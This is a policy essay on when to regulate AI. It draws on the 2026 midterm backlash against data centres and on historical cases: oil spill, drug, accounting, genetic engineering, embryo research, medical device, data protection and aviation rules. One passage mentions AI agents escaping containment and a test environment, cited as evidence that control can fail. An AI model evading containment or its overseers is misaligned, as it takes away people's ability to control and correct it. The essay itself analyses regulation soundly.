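*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A truck driver in Minnesota interviewed for the article feared losing his job to self-driving lorries and also mentioned the film *Terminator*. Evidently, a person's fears can come from both their work and films. The poll can't show how much of the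 concern came from researchers' warnings, from the news, or from using the technology.

The elections of November 2026 are better evidence of which fears lead to action. The main AI issue was data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says they were hardly an issue a year earlier, and calls the change in opinion a "moral panic". Voters worried most that data centres would raise electricity prices. Most of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. The industry lost 39 of the 41 by Reason's count and 40 by Gage's.

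Researchers and journalists disagree about how much this mattered in the other races. In an NBC poll in October, only 3 percent of voters named data centres as the country's most important issue. Yet in the exit polls, 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. Both figures can be right, because people often call an issue important when asked about it, even if they wouldn't have raised it themselves. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

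Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) points out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. This is weak evidence that they lost because of AI. The average Republican was rated on the same scorecard as leaning towards support for data centres, and Republicans lost nearly everywhere, so most of the losers would probably have been boosters whatever voters thought about AI. Reason notes that Democrats who advertised about data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thinks the issue helped shape key races. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, think AI decided few votes but that the fight over data centres changed policy in many contested states.

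The backlash against data centres looks like a cascade in some ways. Opinion changed fast, politicians of both parties adopted the new view, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) predicts stricter rules. But the warnings that critics usually blame for alarm had little to do with it. Voters were thinking about their bills and neighbourhoods, and few of them relied on news coverage to learn that a large building was going up nearby. Some of the resulting rules may still be poor. A moratorium blocks data centres that would cover their own costs as well as those that would raise everybody's bills. A rule on who pays for new power lines would address the complaint more directly.

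The election may matter most for rules that voters were hardly thinking about. Their anger about electricity could help to pass a law about dangerous AI models. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, agrees that AI didn't decide most votes, but expects the new Democratic majorities to pass a law in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. President Trump would have to sign it, which Hashim thinks is now more likely but far from certain.

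### Whether the warnings were exaggerated

What counts as exaggerated news coverage of AI has changed. Ortutay and Sanders write that the risk of powerful models evading human control, "once the stuff of science fiction", has become a more pressing concern, and that even leaders of AI companies are calling for a slowdown.

The failures to contain AI agents and the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found make some early warnings look much more accurate than they did at the time. People who said in 2016 that AI might soon become very capable were closer to the truth than Thierer and colleagues were a year later. The containment failures also support the more specific warning that developers would struggle to control what their systems do. A journalist who called that idea science fiction in 2018 misjudged it at least as badly as one who illustrated every article with a picture of the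 Terminator.

The case for the most extreme warnings is less clear. An AI agent that escapes a test environment shows that containment can fail, but a catastrophe would also require it to do enormous damage before anyone stopped it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent probability to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The incidents give some reason to raise that estimate, but they don't justify headlines that treat extinction as likely. They don't refute the estimate either, because events so far would look much the same whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

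A warning can lead to bad law even if it later proves right. In 2016, Karnofsky took the risks seriously but doubted that regulating the AI of the day would help. Whether early publicity did harm therefore depends on the rules it produced as well as on whether the danger was real. Few governments had passed binding AI laws before 2023.

### Laws passed after crises

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that puts a problem on the agenda. Thomas Birkland applies it to rare events, such as oil spills, that do harm or reveal the possibility of harm, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. The release of ChatGPT injured nobody, but it had much the same effect on governments because it showed the public and officials at the same time what language models could do.

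Once an issue has public attention, the policy response depends on which proposals are ready. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely separately. A law becomes possible when they briefly come together, and by then it is usually too late to start designing a solution. Advocates therefore keep proposals ready and wait for a problem to attach them to. This is a good argument for early research, but it also implies that the proposal they attach may not fit the problem very well.

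The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is probably the best case for preparation. Congress had argued about oil spill liability since the 1970s without agreeing. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and 17 months later Congress passed the act with no votes against it. The act increased liability for spills and required new tankers to have double hulls, an idea engineers had discussed for years. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated in 2011 that double hulls reduce the average spill size by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges.

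The 1962 drug law shows how public alarm about one problem can help pass a proposal written for another. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings since 1959, mainly about high drug prices, and the resulting bill was struggling to pass. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad, had nearly gone on sale in the United States. Congress passed a law within months. Its most important provision required companies to prove that new drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe. Pharmacologists had explained at the hearings why doctors' impressions were no substitute for controlled trials, and the law reflected their advice. The economist Sam Peltzman later argued that the law did more harm than good by reducing the number of new drugs. Others think that number was falling anyway, and few people would now give up the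 requirement to prove that drugs work.

Research seems to have helped less in 2002. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud the following June. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about five weeks later. Roberta Romano of Yale compared several of the act's main requirements, including independent audit committees and limits on the other services auditors may sell to their clients, with existing studies. In Romano's reading, most of the studies gave no reason to expect these measures to work, and Congress paid almost no attention to the studies. The measures came from people who had wanted them for years for other reasons.

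Robert Prentice and David Spence replied that Romano had read the evidence selectively. In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than a decade of research on the Act. They found that financial reporting seemed to have improved and compliance costs had fallen, but that nobody could say with confidence how much of the improvement the law had caused. The Act is the standard example of a bad law made in a panic, but it is uncertain whether it was a bad law.

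The speed at which these laws passed doesn't explain the differences between them very well. Congress took about as long to respond to thalidomide as to Enron. In the two more successful cases, specialists had already worked out how the rule would function, and their advice had reached the people drafting the bill. In 2002 the research existed, but nobody had turned it into provisions that a legislator could adopt. This is consistent with the evidence that cities mostly adopt an idea when it fits into a letter they already send. Three well-known laws are a small sample, though, and scholars are more likely to write about a crisis law that went very well or very badly. A proper test would compare quickly passed laws with slowly passed laws on the same subject.

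Transparency duties, incident reports and outside testing for AI are now about as ready as double hulls were in 1989, because lawyers have drafted them and some states already require them. Licensing for the most powerful models is less ready, because nobody has yet agreed on what level of danger should prevent a release. Congress can also draw on its own investigations. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more of these in 2027, and they could produce useful evidence from the companies. But some will be about political disputes. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, quote the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which is unlikely to show how models should be tested.

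Romano proposes that hasty laws expire after a few years unless the legislature, knowing more by then, renews them. John Coffee of Columbia objects that the public will have lost interest by then but the regulated companies will not, so the companies will write the second version. Both arguments are plausible, and which is right probably depends on who collects evidence in the meantime. An agency whose staff had tested models for five years could defend a good AI rule at its renewal and admit that a bad one had failed. Without such an agency, Congress would mostly hear from the companies.

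## How early rules shaped genetic engineering and embryo research

Congress acted after thalidomide and the *Exxon Valdez* spill had already caused harm, but scientists and governments began to restrict genetic engineering and embryo research before either had caused a known disaster. These two cases show what can happen in the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is easy to control but its effects are poorly understood.

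### Asilomar and the laboratory guidelines

In 1973 the American biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put frog DNA into a gut bacterium, which copied it as if it were its own. Other biologists worried that later experiments might, for example, create a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, which could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the work.

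They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and airlocks, and biological ones, mainly bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of American biomedical research, turned this scheme into guidelines with four levels of physical containment and a short list of forbidden experiments.

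The guidelines were strict, and the risk estimates behind them were mostly guesses. In September 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, for the highest level of containment. Genentech, a competing company, had largely avoided the restrictions by building the gene from chemicals, and it succeeded first.

Specialists at a 1977 workshop concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium could not cause an epidemic, and later experiments with mice supported this conclusion. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed only basic precautions or none. The NIH director could make these changes without asking Congress. Members of Congress had introduced several bills in 1977 to put similar controls into law, but biologists lobbied against them and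 none passed. If one had passed, relaxing the rules would probably have taken much longer.

The guidelines were therefore very easy to revise. They also fitted other countries' rules fairly well, since Britain and others adopted similar systems. They delayed some work and required some expensive laboratories. It is harder to say how much harm they prevented, because the danger seems to have been much smaller than the scientists feared. They also had gaps. They bound only institutions that took federal money, though companies generally followed them, and the organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda.

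### Two laws for the same crops

By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to move modified organisms from the laboratory into fields. In 1986 the White House published a framework that relied on existing laws and divided regulation among three agencies, responsible for food, farming and pesticides. Its premise was that a product's risk depends on its characteristics, not on how it is made.

The European Commission first proposed rules for genetically modified organisms in 1988, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026). European governments adopted them as Directive 90/220 in April 1990. The directive made genetic modification itself the reason for regulation, so anyone who wanted to release or sell a modified organism needed permission first. It was partly meant to stop national laws from diverging, as Denmark had restricted releases in 1986 and Germany was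 preparing its own law. In that respect, it was the kind of early coordination that Erdélyi and Goldsmith want for AI.

Europe approved products under this law until 1998, then none until May 2004. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified food.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Its panel found in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" and that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe and left the EU free to require approval. By then the freeze was over, but European farmers still planted very few modified crops. Winter, a Bremen environmental lawyer who criticises the latest reform, counts only one authorised for cultivation and calls the procedures costly and lengthy.

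### Timing, food scares and trade

Timing explains little of this history, though people often cite it as a warning against early regulation. The American and European rules came only four years apart, both before the first modified food went on sale in the United States in 1994. If acting early were the problem, the American framework should have stalled too.

The food scares are a better explanation for the freeze. In March 1996 British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. That autumn the first American shipments of modified soya arrived, mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not avoid it. The directive did not change, but governments stopped approving products under it.

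On the same day in 1990, European governments adopted a second directive, on modified organisms in closed laboratories and factories. It regulated the same technology just as early, yet drug companies went on making insulin under it without a comparable revolt. Diabetics could see the benefit of insulin made this way, whereas shoppers gained little from soya that was easier to weed.

Trade interests also mattered. By 1999 American farmers grew modified varieties on about half of their soya land and wanted to export the crop. European farmers grew little soya, so European governments gave up less by refusing modified crops. This helps explain who complained to the WTO, but not why approvals stopped when they did, since European farmers also grew little soya in 1995.

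The directive's design made the freeze possible. National governments voted on individual products, so a few of them could hold up the whole system once voters lost trust in it. American agencies decided without such a vote. But a later law would not obviously have been better. When the EU replaced the directive in 2001, with ten more years of evidence, it made the rules stricter.

The American approach also had problems, because old laws did not always fit new products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated a fast-growing genetically modified salmon as an animal drug and took about twenty years to approve it.

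### The EU's second attempt

Newer techniques such as CRISPR can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding DNA from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the resulting plants still came under the old rules. Breeders who mutate a plant's DNA with radiation remained exempt from authorisation, although their method is far less precise. Wasmer (2019) notes that inspectors may be unable to tell an edited plant from a conventionally bred one, which would make the ruling hard to enforce.

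Slow approval can also stop research before it produces a product. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites a study of modified crops in which companies suspended further investment when approval decisions took longer than six years.

The EU finally passed a new law on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories. The first covers plants with small changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding, which are exempt from most of the old rules. Plants with larger changes still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and member states can ban their cultivation. A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide can't enter the first category, however small the change. Seed bags must be labelled, but food from first-category plants need not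 be.

According to the European Commission, the law will apply from July 2028, ten years after the court ruling. The Commission spent about a year and a half on a study and two more years preparing a proposal, and the negotiations took another three. The process was thorough but very slow for a correction that many scientists had wanted from the start.

According to Verfassungsblog, a European consumer organisation wrote to the Commission in 1992 that some products might later qualify for a faster procedure, once regulators had experience assessing them. Waiting for experience was sensible, but nobody was responsible for deciding when regulators had enough. The 2001 directive required the Commission to report on how the law was working, but the Commission did not do so.

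The new law also requires monitoring and lets the Commission adjust the technical limits as new evidence emerges. According to Verfassungsblog, some of those limits, such as one of 20 base pairs (letters of DNA), have little scientific basis. A poorly supported limit does less harm if officials can change it.

The EU's crop rules do badly on cost and revision, two of the four tests also applied to the laboratory guidelines. They also fit poorly with the rules of exporting countries, where farmers may plant a crop years before Europe permits its import. The rules may have reassured some shoppers, but they probably prevented little physical harm, since decades of assessments have found no new hazards from conventional genetic modification.

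### The Warnock inquiry and the 14-day limit

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos in a dish, and scientists wanted to study the ones that patients didn't need. The British government waited four years before it appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority for clinics and laboratories, and a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days.

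The 14-day limit has a biological basis. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that around day 14 the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. These changes don't require research to stop there, however, and three of the committee's 16 members wanted no embryo research at all. Warnock also valued a limit that an inspector could check. "Everyone can count up to 14", she said, according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

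Parliament took another six years to legislate, and the delay changed the result. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, and scientists campaigned to explain what the research was for. In April 1990 a London team announced pregnancies from embryos it had screened for inherited disease. Days later, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research.

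Parliament would thus have passed opposite laws five years apart. Whether the later one was better depends on one's view of the embryo. Supporters of the research can cite the episode as a good argument for preparing first and legislating later, with voluntary rules in the meantime. Opponents can reply that the scientists used the delay to lobby.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the regulator that Warnock had proposed, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The Act's 14-day limit has lasted ever since, and Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, calls it remarkable for doing so. The limit also proved a good fit, since many other countries adopted a version of it.

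But for most of that time the limit stopped almost nobody. In 1984 researchers could keep an embryo alive for only about a week, and it was 2016 before two teams reported reaching 12 or 13 days. A rule is easy to keep when nobody is able to break it, and this one has faced a real test only in the last ten years, so its long life is weak evidence that it was well designed.

The definitions in the Act have caused more trouble. The Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, so in 2001 a court held that it didn't cover cloned embryos, which scientists make without fertilisation. Parliament rushed through a ban on reproductive cloning within weeks, and higher courts later decided that the Act did cover cloned embryos. Scientists can now build structures from stem cells that closely resemble embryos, but the Act wasn't written with these in mind and doesn't cover them.

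### The United States without a regulator

In 1979, five years before Warnock, a federal Ethics Advisory Board in the United States found research on embryos acceptable up to 14 days. The government let the board lapse in 1980, and because federally funded IVF research needed the board's review, no IVF research received federal funding. Congress removed that requirement in 1993. In 1996 it banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, and it has renewed the ban in the budget every year since.

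This banned public funding almost entirely but set no national limit on private research. Some states prohibit embryo research and others pay for it. A 1992 law requires IVF clinics to report their success rates, but no national body like the HFEA licenses them. BBC Science Focus lists the United States among the countries where the 14-day rule applies, though the US rule depends on professional guidelines, not a federal statute.

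The American arrangement does worse than the British one on fit and probably on cost, since it pushed scientists out of the publicly funded laboratories where others could have checked their work. It is less clear that it harmed patients more. Timing again explains little, because an early American report reached much the same conclusion as the British one. The American government was unwilling to act on it, largely because embryo research had become part of the conflict over abortion.

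Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, has proposed the British case as a model for AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, objects that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, which makes it easier to debate and set limits beyond that goal. He also notes how much of Harding's account depends on the personal qualities of Warnock and Margaret Thatcher. Both objections are fair, though the second applies to most successful laws. The licensing body may be easier to copy than the 14-day limit on embryo research, because a regulator can work without a single clear limit and nobody has found an equivalent one for AI.

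### Proposals to extend the limit

At a conference in 2024 the HFEA recommended a longer limit, which BioNews reports would be 28 days. Researchers could then study a stage of development they know little about, and perhaps learn more about miscarriage and genetic disease. But the regulator can only advise. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, says any change is a matter for government and Parliament.

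The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has been reviewing the options. It held a citizens' summit with more than 100 participants and planned to publish its final report in autumn 2026. In a study reported by BBC Science Focus, members of the public largely supported an extension, though some feared it could lead to genetically altered people. The campaign group Right To Life UK opposes an extension.

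A 28-day limit would probably allow considerably more than researchers can yet achieve, as the 14-day limit did in 1990. It would also show that Parliament can change the limit, which worries some opponents more than the extra fortnight does. They argue that a limit isn't really a limit if it is extended whenever scientists reach it. Supporters can answer that a rule based on what was known in 1984 should be open to revision.

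### How long narrow decisions last

These histories can't show how often early rules persist. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has measured the persistence of more than 800 American state policies that were the subject of close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints the study's abstract.

Freitas-Groff's study compares proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, using votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A proposal that won 50.5 percent of the vote was probably about as popular and as sensible as one that won 49.5 percent. If the proposals that passed are far more likely to be law decades later, the vote itself is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

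Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, slightly under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with slightly under 40 percent of the narrow losers, which had become law by some later route. Policies that lose do get further chances. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that towns where a land conservation measure narrowly failed later held about half a referendum more, on average, than towns where one narrowly passed.

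Inattention best fits Freitas-Groff's data. People care about an issue around the time of the vote and then stop thinking about it. There was no sign that policies built up their own support. Erdélyi and Goldsmith fear a different kind of lock-in, in which governments defend what they have. Lock-in from inattention may be easier to fix, since a review date or a new report could bring the issue back to people's attention.

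The result is mostly a reason for caution about early AI rules. In the option-value example with a low cost of entrenchment, an early rule was worth having only if the government was at least 74 percent likely to repeal it once it proved unnecessary. Only about a fifth of the measures that narrowly passed were no longer in force after a hundred years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the surviving measures were presumably worth keeping, but the second is still a reason to doubt that legislatures routinely repeal their mistakes.

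Freitas-Groff counted a policy as persisting if some version of it was in force, so Britain's embryo law would count despite its amendments. Freitas-Groff also found hints that policies persist less when politicians can bargain over the details, as with taxes. Technical AI rules may be more like taxes than like a yes-or-no ballot question, because a government can raise or lower their thresholds.

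### The first device of its kind

Early rules can also do harm because they are vague. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied how long the FDA took to approve high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers and heart valves. The data cover 847 devices submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts these devices into 249 narrow product codes, so Stern could compare the first device in each code with the next one submitted after the first was approved.

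The pioneers spent 34 percent, or 7.2 months, longer under review than later entrants, after adjusting for the company, the medical specialty, the year, the company's experience with the FDA and whether the device qualified for a faster track. Stern estimates that the delay adds about 7 percent to the cost of bringing a device to market. For drugs, later entrants waited slightly longer than pioneers. The FDA had regulated drugs for decades and had settled what an application should contain, whereas it began to regulate devices only in 1976.

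Stern's study of heart devices suggests that unfamiliar technology did not cause the delay. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. Later models with a different design received a new product code, although reviewers already understood how defibrillators worked. If novelty were the problem, the first device in such a code should have been approved quickly, but being first in a code still added 5 to 7 months. Being the first device with a given function added no measurable further delay.

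Whether the FDA had published its criteria did seem to matter. Stern compared average approval times for four groups of heart devices before and after the agency issued formal guidance.

| Device | Months before guidance | Months after guidance | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Other stents | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Catheters for treating heart rhythm | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |

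Adjusted approval times fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, after the guidance. This is the weakest part of the study, because only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance. The FDA also wrote the guidance after gaining experience with the devices, so reviewers might have become faster anyway. The finding about pioneers rests on much more data, and *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version, reports the same 34 percent. It adds that small firms are less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if delays hurt them most.

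Stern's results complicate the usual argument about when to regulate, because the devices needed approval from the start but nobody told the first applicants what would satisfy the regulator. Drug-coated stents reached the FDA in 2002, but it published its criteria only in 2008, after approving four of them. An AI agency with the power to approve models but no published tests could cause the same kind of delay. It would need some experience to write good tests, but probably less than six years.

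Stern measured speed, not safety, so the longer reviews may have caught some bad devices. The economist Parker Rogers found that when the FDA loosened its device rules, innovation and market entry increased, procedure prices fell, and severe adverse events did not rise. For mature technologies, these events even declined, apparently because technical standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced advance review. These findings support relaxing rules once a technology is familiar, but they are much weaker evidence on whether to have rules at the beginning.

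### What made some rules easier to change

The rules in these histories differed greatly in who could change them.

| Rule | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratory guidelines, 1976 | The director of the NIH | Relaxed from 1978 |
| EU rules on modified crops, 1990 | The EU's full legislative process | Tightened in 2001, partly relaxed in 2026 |
| UK 14-day limit, 1990 | Parliament, by a new Act | Unchanged |
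| UK list of permitted research purposes, 1990 | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | Widened in 2001 |
| US ban on federal money for embryo research, 1996 | Congress, every year | Renewed every year |

The rules that changed most easily left the details to someone who could act without a new law. The British Act contains both flexible and fixed rules. In 2001 ministers added research into serious disease to the permitted purposes, which allowed work on embryonic stem cells, but the 14-day limit did not change. Its drafters were arguably right to make the purposes flexible and the limit fixed. Many people accepted embryo research only because the limit was firm, and a limit that the regulator could change might not have won the vote in 1990.

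The American funding ban is some evidence against relying on expiry dates, as Romano does. The ban lapses every year unless Congress renews it, and Congress has renewed it for three decades. An expiry date gives legislators an occasion to reconsider a rule, but it can't make them do so. Unlike Congress, the NIH had a committee of specialists who met regularly, received new evidence and wanted to get the rules right because they had to work under them.

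The NIH's ability to relax its rules quickly was also a weakness, because it funded the research it regulated and the scientists who advised it stood to gain from looser rules. Their judgement looks good today because the danger turned out to be small. If a modified bacterium had caused an outbreak in 1982, people would now cite the quick relaxation as an example of an industry regulating itself. An AI agency that can loosen its rules quickly should be able to tighten them just as quickly, and should not depend on the companies it regulates for its evidence.

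All of this evidence comes from a few famous cases, which make a poor sample. Writers remember Asilomar because it seemed to go well and European crop rules because they seemed to go badly. Few remember early rules that worked without attracting attention or that everybody ignored. Percy and colleagues observe that every side in the debate about early regulation has often-cited examples, all of them contested. Those who favour delay can cite the early car industry, while those who fear it can cite the radioactive drinks that companies once sold as tonics.

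Freitas-Groff and Stern avoid this problem by studying whole sets of policies and devices, but neither set consists of early rules for new technologies. A better study would list every binding rule that a group of countries made within, say, five years of a technology's first sale, including the forgotten ones. Researchers would record who could amend each rule, how soon anyone did, and whether the change followed new evidence or a change of government. The main lesson people draw from Asilomar would be wrong if rules that agencies could amend followed the evidence no better than statutes did.

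## Whether early international agreement prevented divergence in data protection, aviation and atomic energy

Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect governments that coordinate early to end up with fewer conflicting laws. Data protection, civil aviation and atomic energy offer a test of this, because experts worked on international rules for all three early on, and decades have passed since.

| | Data protection | Civil aviation | Atomic energy |
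|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert work | National committees and the Council of Europe, about 1970–1974 | Congresses of lawyers and aeronauts, 1880–1910 | Memoranda and reports by scientists and officials, 1944–1946 |
| First national laws | Hesse, 1970; Sweden, 1973 | Britain, 1911 | United States, 1946 |
| First international agreement | OECD guidelines, 1980 (not binding); Convention 108, 1981 | Paris Convention, 1919 | Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1956 |
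| Main later agreement or law | EU directive, 1995; GDPR, 2016 | Chicago Convention, 1944 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| What still diverged | General laws in Europe, piecemeal ones in the United States | Rival treaties until 1944; airline routes and fares afterwards | National arsenals |

In all three fields, governments concluded their first binding agreement eight to eleven years after the first national law. None of the three is therefore a case where governments agreed before any country had legislated. They are still evidence on whether an agreement within about a decade of the first laws keeps later laws consistent, and on what happens to early expert work that governments at first reject. The gap between first law and first agreement was shorter for AI. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, among the first binding AI rules anywhere, took effect in March 2022, and the Council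 of Europe adopted its AI treaty in May 2024.

### Data protection

Governments began moving their records onto computers in the 1960s, and people worried about how officials might use them. In October 1970 the West German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law, which covered the state's own computers and created a commissioner to oversee them. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973. It required anyone who kept a computer register of people to get a licence from a new Data Inspection Board, and a further permit to send the data abroad.

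Experts in several countries were arriving at similar principles for data protection. A British committee in 1972 and an American one in 1973 both recommended, among other things, that people should be able to see their records and that organisations should not use information for a new purpose without permission. The Council of Europe recommended much the same to its members in 1973 and 1974. In 1992 the political scientist Colin Bennett compared Sweden, the United States, West Germany and Britain, and found that their laws had converged on the same principles but enforced them very differently. Sweden licensed registers of personal data, West Germany relied on commissioners who gave advice, and the United States mostly left people to go to court.

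The OECD's guidelines of September 1980 continued this pattern. American officials suspected European governments of restricting data exports to protect their own computer companies, and wanted a common standard that would keep data moving. An expert group under the Australian judge Michael Kirby took about two years to agree on eight principles and a request that governments not restrict data flows more than privacy required. Each country could choose to enforce the principles by law or by encouraging companies to regulate themselves. The United States mostly chose self-regulation. Its Privacy Act of 1974 covered only federal agencies. Well over a hundred American companies endorsed the guidelines, apparently without changing much. Congress later protected particular kinds of records, such as video rentals in 1988, but fifty years after the Privacy Act it still had no general privacy law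 for private companies.

Binding law did more to reduce divergence, though slowly. The Council of Europe opened its data protection treaty, Convention 108, for signature in January 1981. Parties had to pass a law that followed its principles, and in return they could not normally block data transfers to one another on privacy grounds. Britain passed its first data protection law in 1984, largely because British companies feared that other European countries would stop sending them data. But Italy had no general law until 1996, and in 1989 the French regulator would not let Fiat send its French employees' records to Italy until the parent company signed a contract to protect them. In 1995 the European Community adopted a directive that required its members to pass data protection laws. These national laws still differed, so in 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),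 which applies directly in every member state.

Europe took 35 years to move from a shared data protection treaty to a single law, even with a common legislature and court, which the rest of the world lacks.

The gap with the United States was harder to close. The 1995 directive barred companies from sending personal data to countries without adequate protection, and American law didn't qualify. In 2000 the two sides agreed that American companies could receive European data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. The EU's highest court struck down this arrangement in 2015 and its successor in 2020, mainly because American intelligence agencies could obtain the data with too few limits. Negotiators had agreed on what companies should do, but both agreements failed over national security, which the OECD guidelines had let governments exempt. A third arrangement has been in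 place since 2023.

Early soft law thus gave countries a common vocabulary and similar individual rights, but they still differed on enforcement and on rules for private companies and government surveillance. Most of the later convergence happened because countries followed the European model, partly, as Smuha says of the GDPR, to keep access to the European market. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws in early 2023, and many of those laws followed that model. The early experts still deserve some credit, because the European laws that spread contained their principles.

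### Civil aviation

The Institute of International Law put aviation on its agenda in 1880, 23 years before the Wright brothers flew, according to *The Paris Convention of 1910*, part of a history by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Governments became interested after 1908, when at least ten German balloons allegedly landed in France, most of them carrying army officers. France invited 19 European states to Paris in 1910, and in six weeks they drafted a convention of 55 articles on matters such as registration, certificates of airworthiness and the rules of the air.

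The conference failed because governments couldn't agree whether a country had to give foreign aircraft the same treatment as its own. Some wanted the air to be free, like the high seas, while others wanted each state to control the air above it. ICAO thinks the real obstacle was political, since Europe was preparing for war. In 1911 the British Parliament gave the government power to close British airspace, including parts of the Channel, and many other European countries passed similar laws. National laws came first despite thirty years of expert work and a nearly complete treaty.

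The First World War settled the argument over airspace in favour of state control, because governments that had seen bombers would not give it up. The war also produced better aircraft and left pilots looking for work. A commission of the Paris Peace Conference began drafting a convention in March 1919, and 27 states signed it that October. The commission worked quickly because it built on the failed draft of 1910. ICAO finds remarkable similarities between the two texts, down to the wording of articles and annexes.

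Whether the 1919 Paris Convention on aviation came early depends on the starting point. Governments agreed to it almost forty years after lawyers took up the subject, but in the same year that regular international air services began. ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention* lists the new traffic as one reason regulation had become urgent. When governments failed to agree in 1910, there was little traffic, and the failure did them almost no harm. Traffic and the First World War seem to explain why they agreed when they did.

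The convention was also easy to update because a permanent commission could amend the eight technical annexes, which had the same force as the 43 articles of principle. The annexes covered subjects such as navigation lights, pilots' licences and maps. The convention and annexes filled 66 small pages in 1919. By 1940, the trilingual text filled 156 much larger pages. The commission's secretariat was small, with 28 staff in 1939.

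The treaty was less successful at including every state. By 1940, 33 of about fifty sovereign states were parties to it. Russia and China closed their airspace to international traffic. The United States stayed out partly because of the commission's link to the League of Nations, which the Senate had refused to let it join. ICAO's *ICAN's Global prospects reduced to regionalism* also attributes the limited membership to two articles of the treaty. One let members refuse entry to aircraft from non-member countries, and the other gave members unequal votes.

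Spain declined to join because of those articles, and in 1926 it persuaded 20 other countries to sign a rival convention in Madrid. ICAO's *1926* describes most of the text as virtually identical to the Paris version, apart from the two disputed articles. The Madrid convention never came into force. After the Paris members agreed to equal votes, Spain and Argentina abandoned it and joined the Paris convention. Better drafting in 1919 might have prevented this divergence.

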